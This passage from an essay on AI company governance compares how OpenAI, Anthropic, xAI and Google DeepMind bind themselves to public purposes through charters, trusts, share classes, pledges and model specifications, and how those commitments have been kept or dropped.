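### OpenAI, its critics and the officials

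Campaigners have followed the agreement most closely. Not For Private Gain, which had urged the attorneys general to block OpenAI's earlier plan, published a review in 2026 by staff of two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The review still lists most conditions as met or presumably met, and only a few as potentially breached, including the mission-only clause and the provision of staff. The Report Card, from campaigners who had written to Bonta in May 2026 to criticise the board structure, is harsher. It concludes that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has proved that the company would never put its mission ahead of profit.

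That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since Kolter's two delays count against it. The Report Card also faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission. Gioino (2026) tied that change to the restructuring in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. But only the wording in the tax return changed, and Jennings's office understood the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate to include developing AGI safely.

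OpenAI states in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. When the news organisation CalMatters asked in October 2025 what would keep the Foundation independent, OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI was more forthcoming after the July incident, which it called a possible "warning shot". It published a technical report and urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and monitoring from inside. These assessors could find problems that a part-time committee would miss, but OpenAI admitted them by choice, and its agreement with the attorneys general would not stop it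 from ending the assessments.

Both attorneys general promised to watch OpenAI closely. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His office can meet the company's senior managers every quarter and the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year, but nothing about these meetings is public. In September 2026 his office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Neither attorney general is known to have taken OpenAI to court under the agreement.

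Other authorities have relied on laws that apply to any company. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and the protection of children. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These investigators can ask whether OpenAI misled its customers or failed to protect them, which courts know how to judge, without having to show that it neglected humanity.

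Bonta's inquiry has an advantage over theirs, because he can question the nonprofit's directors about how they used their powers. But it may be expensive for California, which would probably have to pay for outside experts to examine a safety failure. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit pays for his experts only when they review certain major transactions, such as a change of control.

### What a stock market listing would change

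OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the agreement, the mission-only clause or the Foundation's control, which comes from the Class N shares and not from the size of its stake. New share sales had probably reduced that stake from 26% to about 22% by March 2026, and the Foundation still appointed every director.

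A listing would let far more stockholders sue over the balance between profit and mission, and it would also change the pressure on directors. Today a delayed model disappoints a limited group of investors, who may not learn the reason. After a listing, the share price could fall within minutes of the news. The clause would still require directors to ignore the fall, but employees and the Foundation would see at once how much the SSC's caution had cost them.

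A listing might make the agreement easier to check. Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe who controls them and usually have to file their important contracts. These could well include the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, unless OpenAI persuaded regulators that it was not material or that parts should stay confidential. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after the listing.

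The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to surrender the Class N shares, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board. Investors might offer a higher price for a company without a controlling charity, and the directors could argue that the extra money would do more good as grants. The directors would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. He could use that time to ask a court to stop them, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

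## Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the power over it that Bonta and Jennings had over OpenAI. Its seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, set it up as a for-profit company and designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to protect its mission.

In its Form S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording makes building advanced AI part of the mission, whereas OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. An Anthropic director could defend a delay as responsible development, but would find it much harder to argue from the same text that the company should stop. Anthropic's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so they may weigh stockholders'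 losses even in safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors must ignore them.

### The trust and its trustees

When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the stock let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects four of seven directors.

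Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve an aim, and humanity cannot sue them if they neglect it. The trust agreement let the company and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough enforce the trust, although they are the people it is meant to restrain.

The five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. Weinberg reported for The Information that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, and that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. A fall in Anthropic's share price therefore costs them nothing, whereas OpenAI's Foundation could lose billions of dollars by halting a release.

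Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, is also a trustee, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing at length, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

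As late as 22 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Bilanz republished the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

### What changed when Anthropic listed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. They closed at $88.91 the next day. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

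The S-1 sets out five classes of stock for the listed company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, one share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
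| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The main change is Class F, whose single share the founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. A majority of the founders decides how to cast its votes, so any four of the seven control 50.1% of the general vote. Selling more Class A stock does not reduce that percentage. Mark Zuckerberg holds similar power at Meta by himself.

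Under the founders' agreement, if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders voted, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If one founder had left and the other six split evenly, public investors would in effect decide. Under the agreement, a founder leaves the LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F begins to expire once only two founders or their successors remain, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

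The listing also changed how the seventh board seat is filled. Previously, investors with preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Now Class F and Class A holders vote together on three seats. According to the S-1, these were intended for Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and a third person. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can choose that third director even if every other stockholder objects.

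Business partners that hold Class N stock cannot vote, but they still have influence as suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, and Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. With commitments that large, Anthropic needs its next model to sell, regardless of who elects its board.

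### A board divided over a delay

On the day Anthropic listed, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when profit and mission conflict. Such a conflict could arise if the company had finished a model and some directors wanted three more months of safety tests.

If the four trust-elected directors favour the delay and the other three oppose it, the board approves the delay. Only the trust can remove any of the four. The founders could replace their own third director, but that would not change the result. If Dario Amodei released the model anyway, the four could dismiss him as chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman. He would stay on the board for as long as the founders wanted, because their share lets them choose who fills his seat.

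If one of the four sides with the founders, the board votes four to three for release. The trustees cannot overrule the decision because, according to the S-1, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can replace the director who disagreed with them and hope that the board votes again, but customers may already be using the model by then. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but an ordinary release to customers may not be one of them. The directors must also use their own judgment, and they have no obligation to vote as the trustees would like.

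An empty seat would give the founders the advantage. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October, under the certificate in force before the listing. This left the board evenly split, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust had held all four seats only from 14 April, when it appointed the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, until another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. It still had not replaced him when the company asked stockholders to approve the founders' new voting power. The trustees may have been waiting for the right candidate, but they went without the majority they were entitled to while the company was changing how it was controlled.

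All this assumes that the question reaches the board. Managers make most decisions about models, and four directors can overrule only the decisions they hear about. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trust.

### Who can now end the trust's powers

When Anthropic created the LTBT, it let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This was the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter recommended. Until November 2025, one way to use it required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The other required separate majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term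 Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that if stockholders could overrule the trust, it might be unable to do anything they disliked.

loops found that the certificate of incorporation in force in early October allowed the trust's Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, and inferred that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust's unpublished agreement instead. This inference is consistent with Delaware law, which requires the board to propose any amendment to the certificate and gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. Stockholders who tried to abolish Class T by amending the certificate would therefore need the cooperation of the trust's directors and of the trust itself.

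On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together now hold the power to overrule the trust. Four founders could cast the Class F vote for it, but they would also need the employees' Class E stock. Outside investors can no longer overrule the trust without the founders. If all stockholders other than the founders agreed, they would have 49.9% of the general vote, short of even a simple majority.

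This device differs from the one Fried and Reiter admired, which investors controlled. Under the new arrangement, investors who lose patience with the trustees have to persuade the founders, who may agree with the trustees or have their own reasons for keeping them.

The employees are a check on the founders, but they also work for the founders and usually own shares in the company. If the trust stopped a lucrative model and the staff rebelled, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the founders and employees could legally override the trust without threatening to resign. The trustees know this, which may make them cautious about using their powers.

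The company's public benefit status is better protected than the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, the founders' 50.1% would be just enough to approve dropping the status, but the board would first have to propose the change, and the trust elects most of the board. Investors could not drop the status without both the founders and the board. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

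When Class F expires, the trust will have more power than anyone else. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer. But for now, the trust depends on founders who could help end its powers.

### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy required, even if its competitors continued. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that drops this commitment and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

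The change cost Anthropic nothing and removed a promise that might have become extremely expensive, because a pause of unknown length would have meant losing customers to rivals while still paying for computers. Commercial interest and the founders' stated view both favored the change, so the decision is weak evidence of which mattered more.

Anthropic's legal purpose did not prevent it from changing its promise to pause. Such a promise is one way to develop AI responsibly, but a director could sincerely believe that keeping up with less careful companies is another. The promise was only company policy, which the board could change without asking stockholders. If Anthropic had written it into its certificate of incorporation as a limit on the company's powers, a stockholder or Delaware's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

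The old policy gave the LTBT a formal part in this decision by requiring the board to consult it before approving changes. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. They may have agreed with Kaplan or won concessions in private.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up two other restrictions. It had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its terms forbade the use of its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain otherwise.

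Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the military. Anthropic sued in March. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

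The contract was worth $200 million over several years, well under 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February. The label was the greater danger, and Amodei knew of the threat when he refused. The refusal is the strongest of the 2026 cases because the company accepted a large and fairly predictable risk to keep two limits.

The law does not seem to explain Anthropic's refusal. In his public statement, Amodei based the refusal on democratic values and the unreliability of current models in autonomous weapons, not on the certificate. There is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part. OpenAI, whose directors have a stricter legal duty on safety, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same abuses, so the two companies may have disagreed more about wording and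 how far to trust the Pentagon than about principle. Still, both companies have a legal duty to consider humanity, and they reached opposite decisions a day apart, which suggests that the views of the people in charge mattered more than that duty.

Commercial interest could also explain part of the decision. Many of Anthropic's engineers had joined because of its principles, and the dispute made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the refusal on those grounds. But the commercial benefit was uncertain beforehand, while the government's threat was explicit. Anthropic's later growth, to $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue by Mowshowitz's figures, shows that it could survive the dispute, but not that anyone could have counted on this in February.

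### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic slowed down to a limited extent a month after Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that it would not do so on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

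The delay probably costs Anthropic money, but it is hard to say how much. The company takes in nearly $8 billion every six weeks at its third-quarter rate. It will keep selling its existing models, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added, plus any customers who move to a competitor. Smaller experiments continue, and the company can use the time to prepare a better training run. It can also afford to wait, having just raised more than $100 billion.

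The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The figure is plausible, since competitors do not stop and Anthropic's own research continues. But Amodei's stated reason for the delay was to make the company's systems more secure and better aligned, which the estimate does not measure. Six weeks could help considerably with that even if dangerous AI arrived almost as soon.

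Amodei presented the delay as a judgment about safety, and again the LTBT played no visible part. Anthropic's legal status may have made the decision easier, but the directors of an ordinary company could honestly have said that a security failure would cost far more than a six-week delay. The founders also had other reasons to act, since the company had listed eleven days earlier and prominent critics had just called it unsafe. Anthropic could therefore have made the same choice without a purpose clause, though none of this proves that the founders acted for the sake of appearances.

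Anthropic's delay is only company policy, like the promise it dropped in February. If Anthropic starts training earlier than planned, or goes ahead with releases before its filters are ready, nobody outside the company has an obvious legal claim.

The purpose clause may matter more for a planned gift. In October, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for donations to nonprofits or other support for its mission, according to Bilanz. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, that is about $75 billion. Delaware courts have required ordinary companies' charitable gifts to be reasonable in size, and a stockholder could plausibly challenge one this large. A PBC with a mission to benefit humanity has a much better defence. However, "other support" could cover spending close to the company's own interests, so the value of the gift depends on who controls the fund and what it pays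 for.

### Whether staying at the frontier serves the mission

Anthropic says it competes because powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and a careful developer can do more good among the leaders than from behind. It argues that a leading developer can study the risks of the most capable models, influence industry practice and speak to governments with authority. In the S-1, it describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". It points to sacrifices it has made, such as restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and not building image and video generators. The decision about generators is a weaker example, because the company says it wanted the computing power for research and safety, and concentrating on fewer products is also ordinary business strategy.

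Critics answer that this reasoning lets the company do whatever its competitors do. On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement it had organised that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

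The company's own filing supports the accusation about self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if that fails. He also thinks the document plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so this one may understate how much profit the founders would give up. The S-1 does warn investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

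Anthropic's refusal in February put billions of dollars at risk, so the critics go too far if they mean that it behaves like any other company. Their objection to the argument itself is stronger. If keeping up with competitors always serves the mission, then the mission can never require Anthropic to fall behind, and a director could not use it to oppose the next, more dangerous model. The AI Futures Project's estimate supports Kaplan's view that one company's pause does little to slow the field. But if Anthropic can wait six weeks and remain among the leaders, it could have been more cautious than it promised to be in February.

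## xAI and Google DeepMind: purposes dropped or never made binding

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a public purpose in force, so neither shows what a leading AI developer does without one. Elon Musk's company xAI had a public purpose for about thirteen months, then removed it. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a legal structure that would protect its mission and never got one.

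### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

X.AI Corp. began on 9 March 2023 with ordinary for-profit articles, according to Nevada's filing history (SilverFlume, *Nevada Incorporation of xAI*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute reports that the company amended them in April to become a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole.

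This is the standard purpose in B Lab's model law, and it could apply to any kind of company. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported xAI's registered purpose as advancing scientific discovery and deepening "understanding of the universe", which is closer to how the company advertised itself. Neither version mentions safety. Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

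Probably no public official could have enforced xAI's purpose. The Institute cited no statute for its claim that Nevada's attorney general can sue, and one of its sources was a web page about versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* reported that only a director or a large shareholder could bring a claim. Gizmodo is probably right, because B Lab's model law, which Nevada's statute resembles, has the same restriction.

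xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024 by amending its articles again. Under the model law, such a change needs a two-thirds vote of every class of shares. xAI has not disclosed who voted or why, but it needed no consent from a court, a regulator or the public. Later that month it announced that investors had put in $6 billion. Companies often rewrite their articles for a large funding round, so the investors may have wanted the change, or xAI may simply have wanted to be rid of the yearly report.

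The amendment was a public record, but it took fifteen months for anyone to draw attention to it. xAI's lawyers called the company a Nevada benefit corporation when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, and again in May 2025. xAI was accusing OpenAI of abandoning a public mission while claiming a status it had given up. Journalists repeated the mistake, including Fortune (2025), which listed xAI beside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. In July 2025 Christopher Marquis, a Cambridge professor, still counted xAI among such companies in Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, which dismissed the form as "ethics-washing". xAI's decision to drop the status would have strengthened his argument, but he did not know about it.

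CNBC and the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology disclosed the change on 25 August 2025. Murray had found that hardly any benefit corporations publish a benefit report, so a missing one would not have stood out as an earlier sign of the change.

Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. xAI had removed its public purpose before the first deal, so neither deal had to account for it. If the purpose had still been in force, the model law would have required another two-thirds vote for a merger that ended it.

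In summer 2024, within months of the exit, xAI began powering a new data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines, and residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider the environment, but they could still have put computing power first. The exit therefore probably made little difference in Memphis, though it is hard to be sure because the directors never had to explain how they would have weighed the environment against computing power.

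### DeepMind's bid for a separate structure

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership or decisions. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement put the board in charge of any AGI that DeepMind built. This would have given the board formal power similar to that later held by OpenAI's nonprofit. But because the public could not read the agreement, only its parties could enforce it, and the founders who had negotiated it now worked for Google.

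DeepMind's founders later asked for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among their proposals. The founders reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they were trying to build, according to a passage from The Verge in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Google replied that greater independence made no sense given how much it had spent on the laboratory. It ended the talks in late April 2021 and left ethical review of DeepMind's work to a board of mostly Google executives.

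Google's argument had merit. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. If DeepMind had become a nonprofit, either someone else would have had to fund it or Google would have had to keep funding technology it no longer controlled. OpenAI faced the same problem in 2019 and responded by taking investors' money.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's had settled the powers of their independent board in the merger agreement, before they gave up their shares. DeepMind's founders got a promise of an ethics board at the sale but left the larger question of legal structure for later, when Google owned the company and could refuse. Their remaining leverage was that they and their researchers could leave. Most of them stayed. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, under Hassabis, and DeepMind became the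 centre of Google's AI business.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google DeepMind states that its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The wording is close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's mission statements, but no certificate of incorporation contains it. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, and Google can change the mission by editing a web page.

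Google nevertheless had a definite rule for several years. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It let the Maven contract lapse. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Still, an ordinary corporation with no legal duty to humanity gave up a chance at far more money than the $200 million contract that Anthropic put at risk in 2026.

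Google deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google's management could do this without consulting stockholders or a court, just as Anthropic's board could drop its promise to pause. The pledge held while employees cared strongly about it and management was willing to listen to them. When competitors began seeking military work and managers changed their minds, no law required Google to keep it.

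The companies with binding purposes moved the same way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Anthropic's reversal differed from the others because it gave up its contract to keep two limits.

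### The AI Now study

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). The paper compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and examines whether their legal structures affect what they do. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, judged each company's conduct by comparing its practices with its stated mission.

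The study compares companies with different legal structures: Google belongs to a traditional corporation, while Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. It also compares OpenAI's conduct across its two changes of legal form. If legal structure had a strong effect, one would expect conduct to vary with it.

Lévesque concluded that a legal purpose does not constrain these companies. All three started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". This is because AI is so expensive that a company has to keep raising money to train and run its systems, and so has to keep investors satisfied, whatever its certificate states. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the advance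 summary, claims that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that stock market listings will increase the pressure while giving activists new ways to act as shareholders.

The need for capital explains the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic better than that of Google. Alphabet makes more than $100 billion of profit a year, mostly from advertising, and can pay for its AI without outside money. Yet Google dropped its pledge too. This suggests that competition with other developers matters at least as much as the need for capital, or that managers came to believe in military work for its own sake.

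### What the comparison can show

The word "any" in that conclusion is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 although its executives expected the government's response to cost billions of dollars. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked for two delays and got them. Each of these decisions has a possible commercial motive, but if that is enough to count a decision as a win for financial interest, nothing a company did could be evidence against the conclusion.

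A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what each company would have done under another legal form. Suppose OpenAI's mission-only clause leads its directors to test a model for a month longer than they otherwise would. Outsiders would still see a profitable release, and they could not tell what caused the extra month of testing. Three companies under the same market pressure can look alike even if their legal structures slow them by different amounts.

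Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self doesn't solve this. OpenAI changed its legal form because it needed capital, and the same need would have made it more commercial even if it had stayed a nonprofit. Comparing it with Anthropic doesn't solve it either, because founders choose their structures. People who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to hold back a dangerous model, so a difference in conduct might come entirely from the founders' concerns rather than the legal structure.

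The *AI Safety Index* gives a rough idea of how large the differences are. Its panel of seven experts graded companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table omits the governance grade because it is partly based on legal structure. Legal structure also has a small effect on the overall score, which runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Legal position | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
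|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | 0.65 | D- | F | D |

The two companies with binding purposes have the highest grades, as expected if legal purposes affect conduct. But Google is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and is 0.69 ahead of Meta, another ordinary corporation. Its lead over Meta is larger than the gap between it and either of the PBCs. Grades for safety practice also do not measure how much profit a company gave up. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause development alone if a model came too close to a danger line, a promise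 that could have been very expensive to keep.

The Pentagon dispute comes closer to a fair test because the same customer was pressing companies with different structures at the same time. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI did not visibly resist despite having the most elaborate protection for its mission, while Anthropic resisted with less protection, and credits "leadership conviction, not corporate form". Bloomberg Government's commentary *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* draws the opposite lesson, describing Anthropic's structure as centred on its mission and OpenAI as having become a business that earns income for a charitable parent to give away.

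That description of OpenAI is fair about the Foundation's grants, but it leaves out the mission-only clause. Goldblatt's reading fits the events better, though two companies are too few to settle the question. The effects of conviction and legal form are also hard to separate at Anthropic, where the founders now have the votes to keep themselves on the board.

xAI offers a comparison that AI Now's study did not include, a company that dropped its public purpose while the same person stayed in charge. If the purpose had been restraining Musk, its removal ought to have been followed by some visible change. Instead, reporters and even the company's own lawyers went on describing xAI as a benefit corporation for a year. This is modest evidence that the status had not been doing much. xAI was a very young company, however, and released its first chatbot only six months before the exit, so there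 was little conduct to compare.

Legal form had a much clearer effect on how the companies could abandon a commitment. Google deleted its pledge in a day, and xAI needed only an amendment that few people read. OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control took ten months, drew in two attorneys general and left the nonprofit in control. Goldblatt argues that structure cannot prevent a failure of governance but can make it "visible, costly, and subject to external response". Structure did this at OpenAI because the company had been a charity and public officials had power over it, but benefit corporation status had none of these effects at xAI.

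## Whether a company's legal purpose reaches its AI systems

A company's legal form can make it harder for the people who run it to abandon a public purpose, but no court can order ChatGPT or Claude to follow a certificate of incorporation. The purpose affects a model's behaviour only if employees turn it into instructions and successfully train the model to follow them.

A company's legal purpose reaches its AI systems mostly through a model specification, a document in which the developer describes how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published the current version of its specification, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026.

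### From the certificate to the model

| Stage | Who decides | What a court or attorney general could examine | How the purpose can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Directors and stockholders, and at OpenAI the Foundation | The public filing | An amendment, or wording that fits any decision |
| Model specification | Employees | Published versions, and internal drafts if the company has to hand them over | A revision, or an exception that the company keeps private |
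| Training | Engineers, and the people who rate answers | Training records, by subpoena or court order | Rewards that favour something else |
| Behaviour | Nobody directly | The released model | Situations that training did not cover |

OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its certificate, but not to change the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. It mentions neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has issued eight versions of the Model Spec, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) reports that the company also rewrote its general principles in April 2026 and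 put less emphasis on AGI. OpenAI did not have to amend its certificate to make that change.

OpenAI posts each version of the Spec with a list of changes, so an attorney general can at least see what the company changed and when. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* points out that regulators and courts care about what a developer intended, and that a published specification is evidence of that intent. If OpenAI publicly barred its models from pushing paid plans but rewarded them for doing so in training, an official could accuse it of misleading customers.

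It is harder to find out whether a company uses other instructions in private. OpenAI says its public Model Spec may omit details but is consistent with how it intends its models to behave. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong forum post, replied that this is little comfort if a stronger model inside the company, used for research or lobbying, follows a different document. Anthropic says in its constitution that the document covers only its general-access models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

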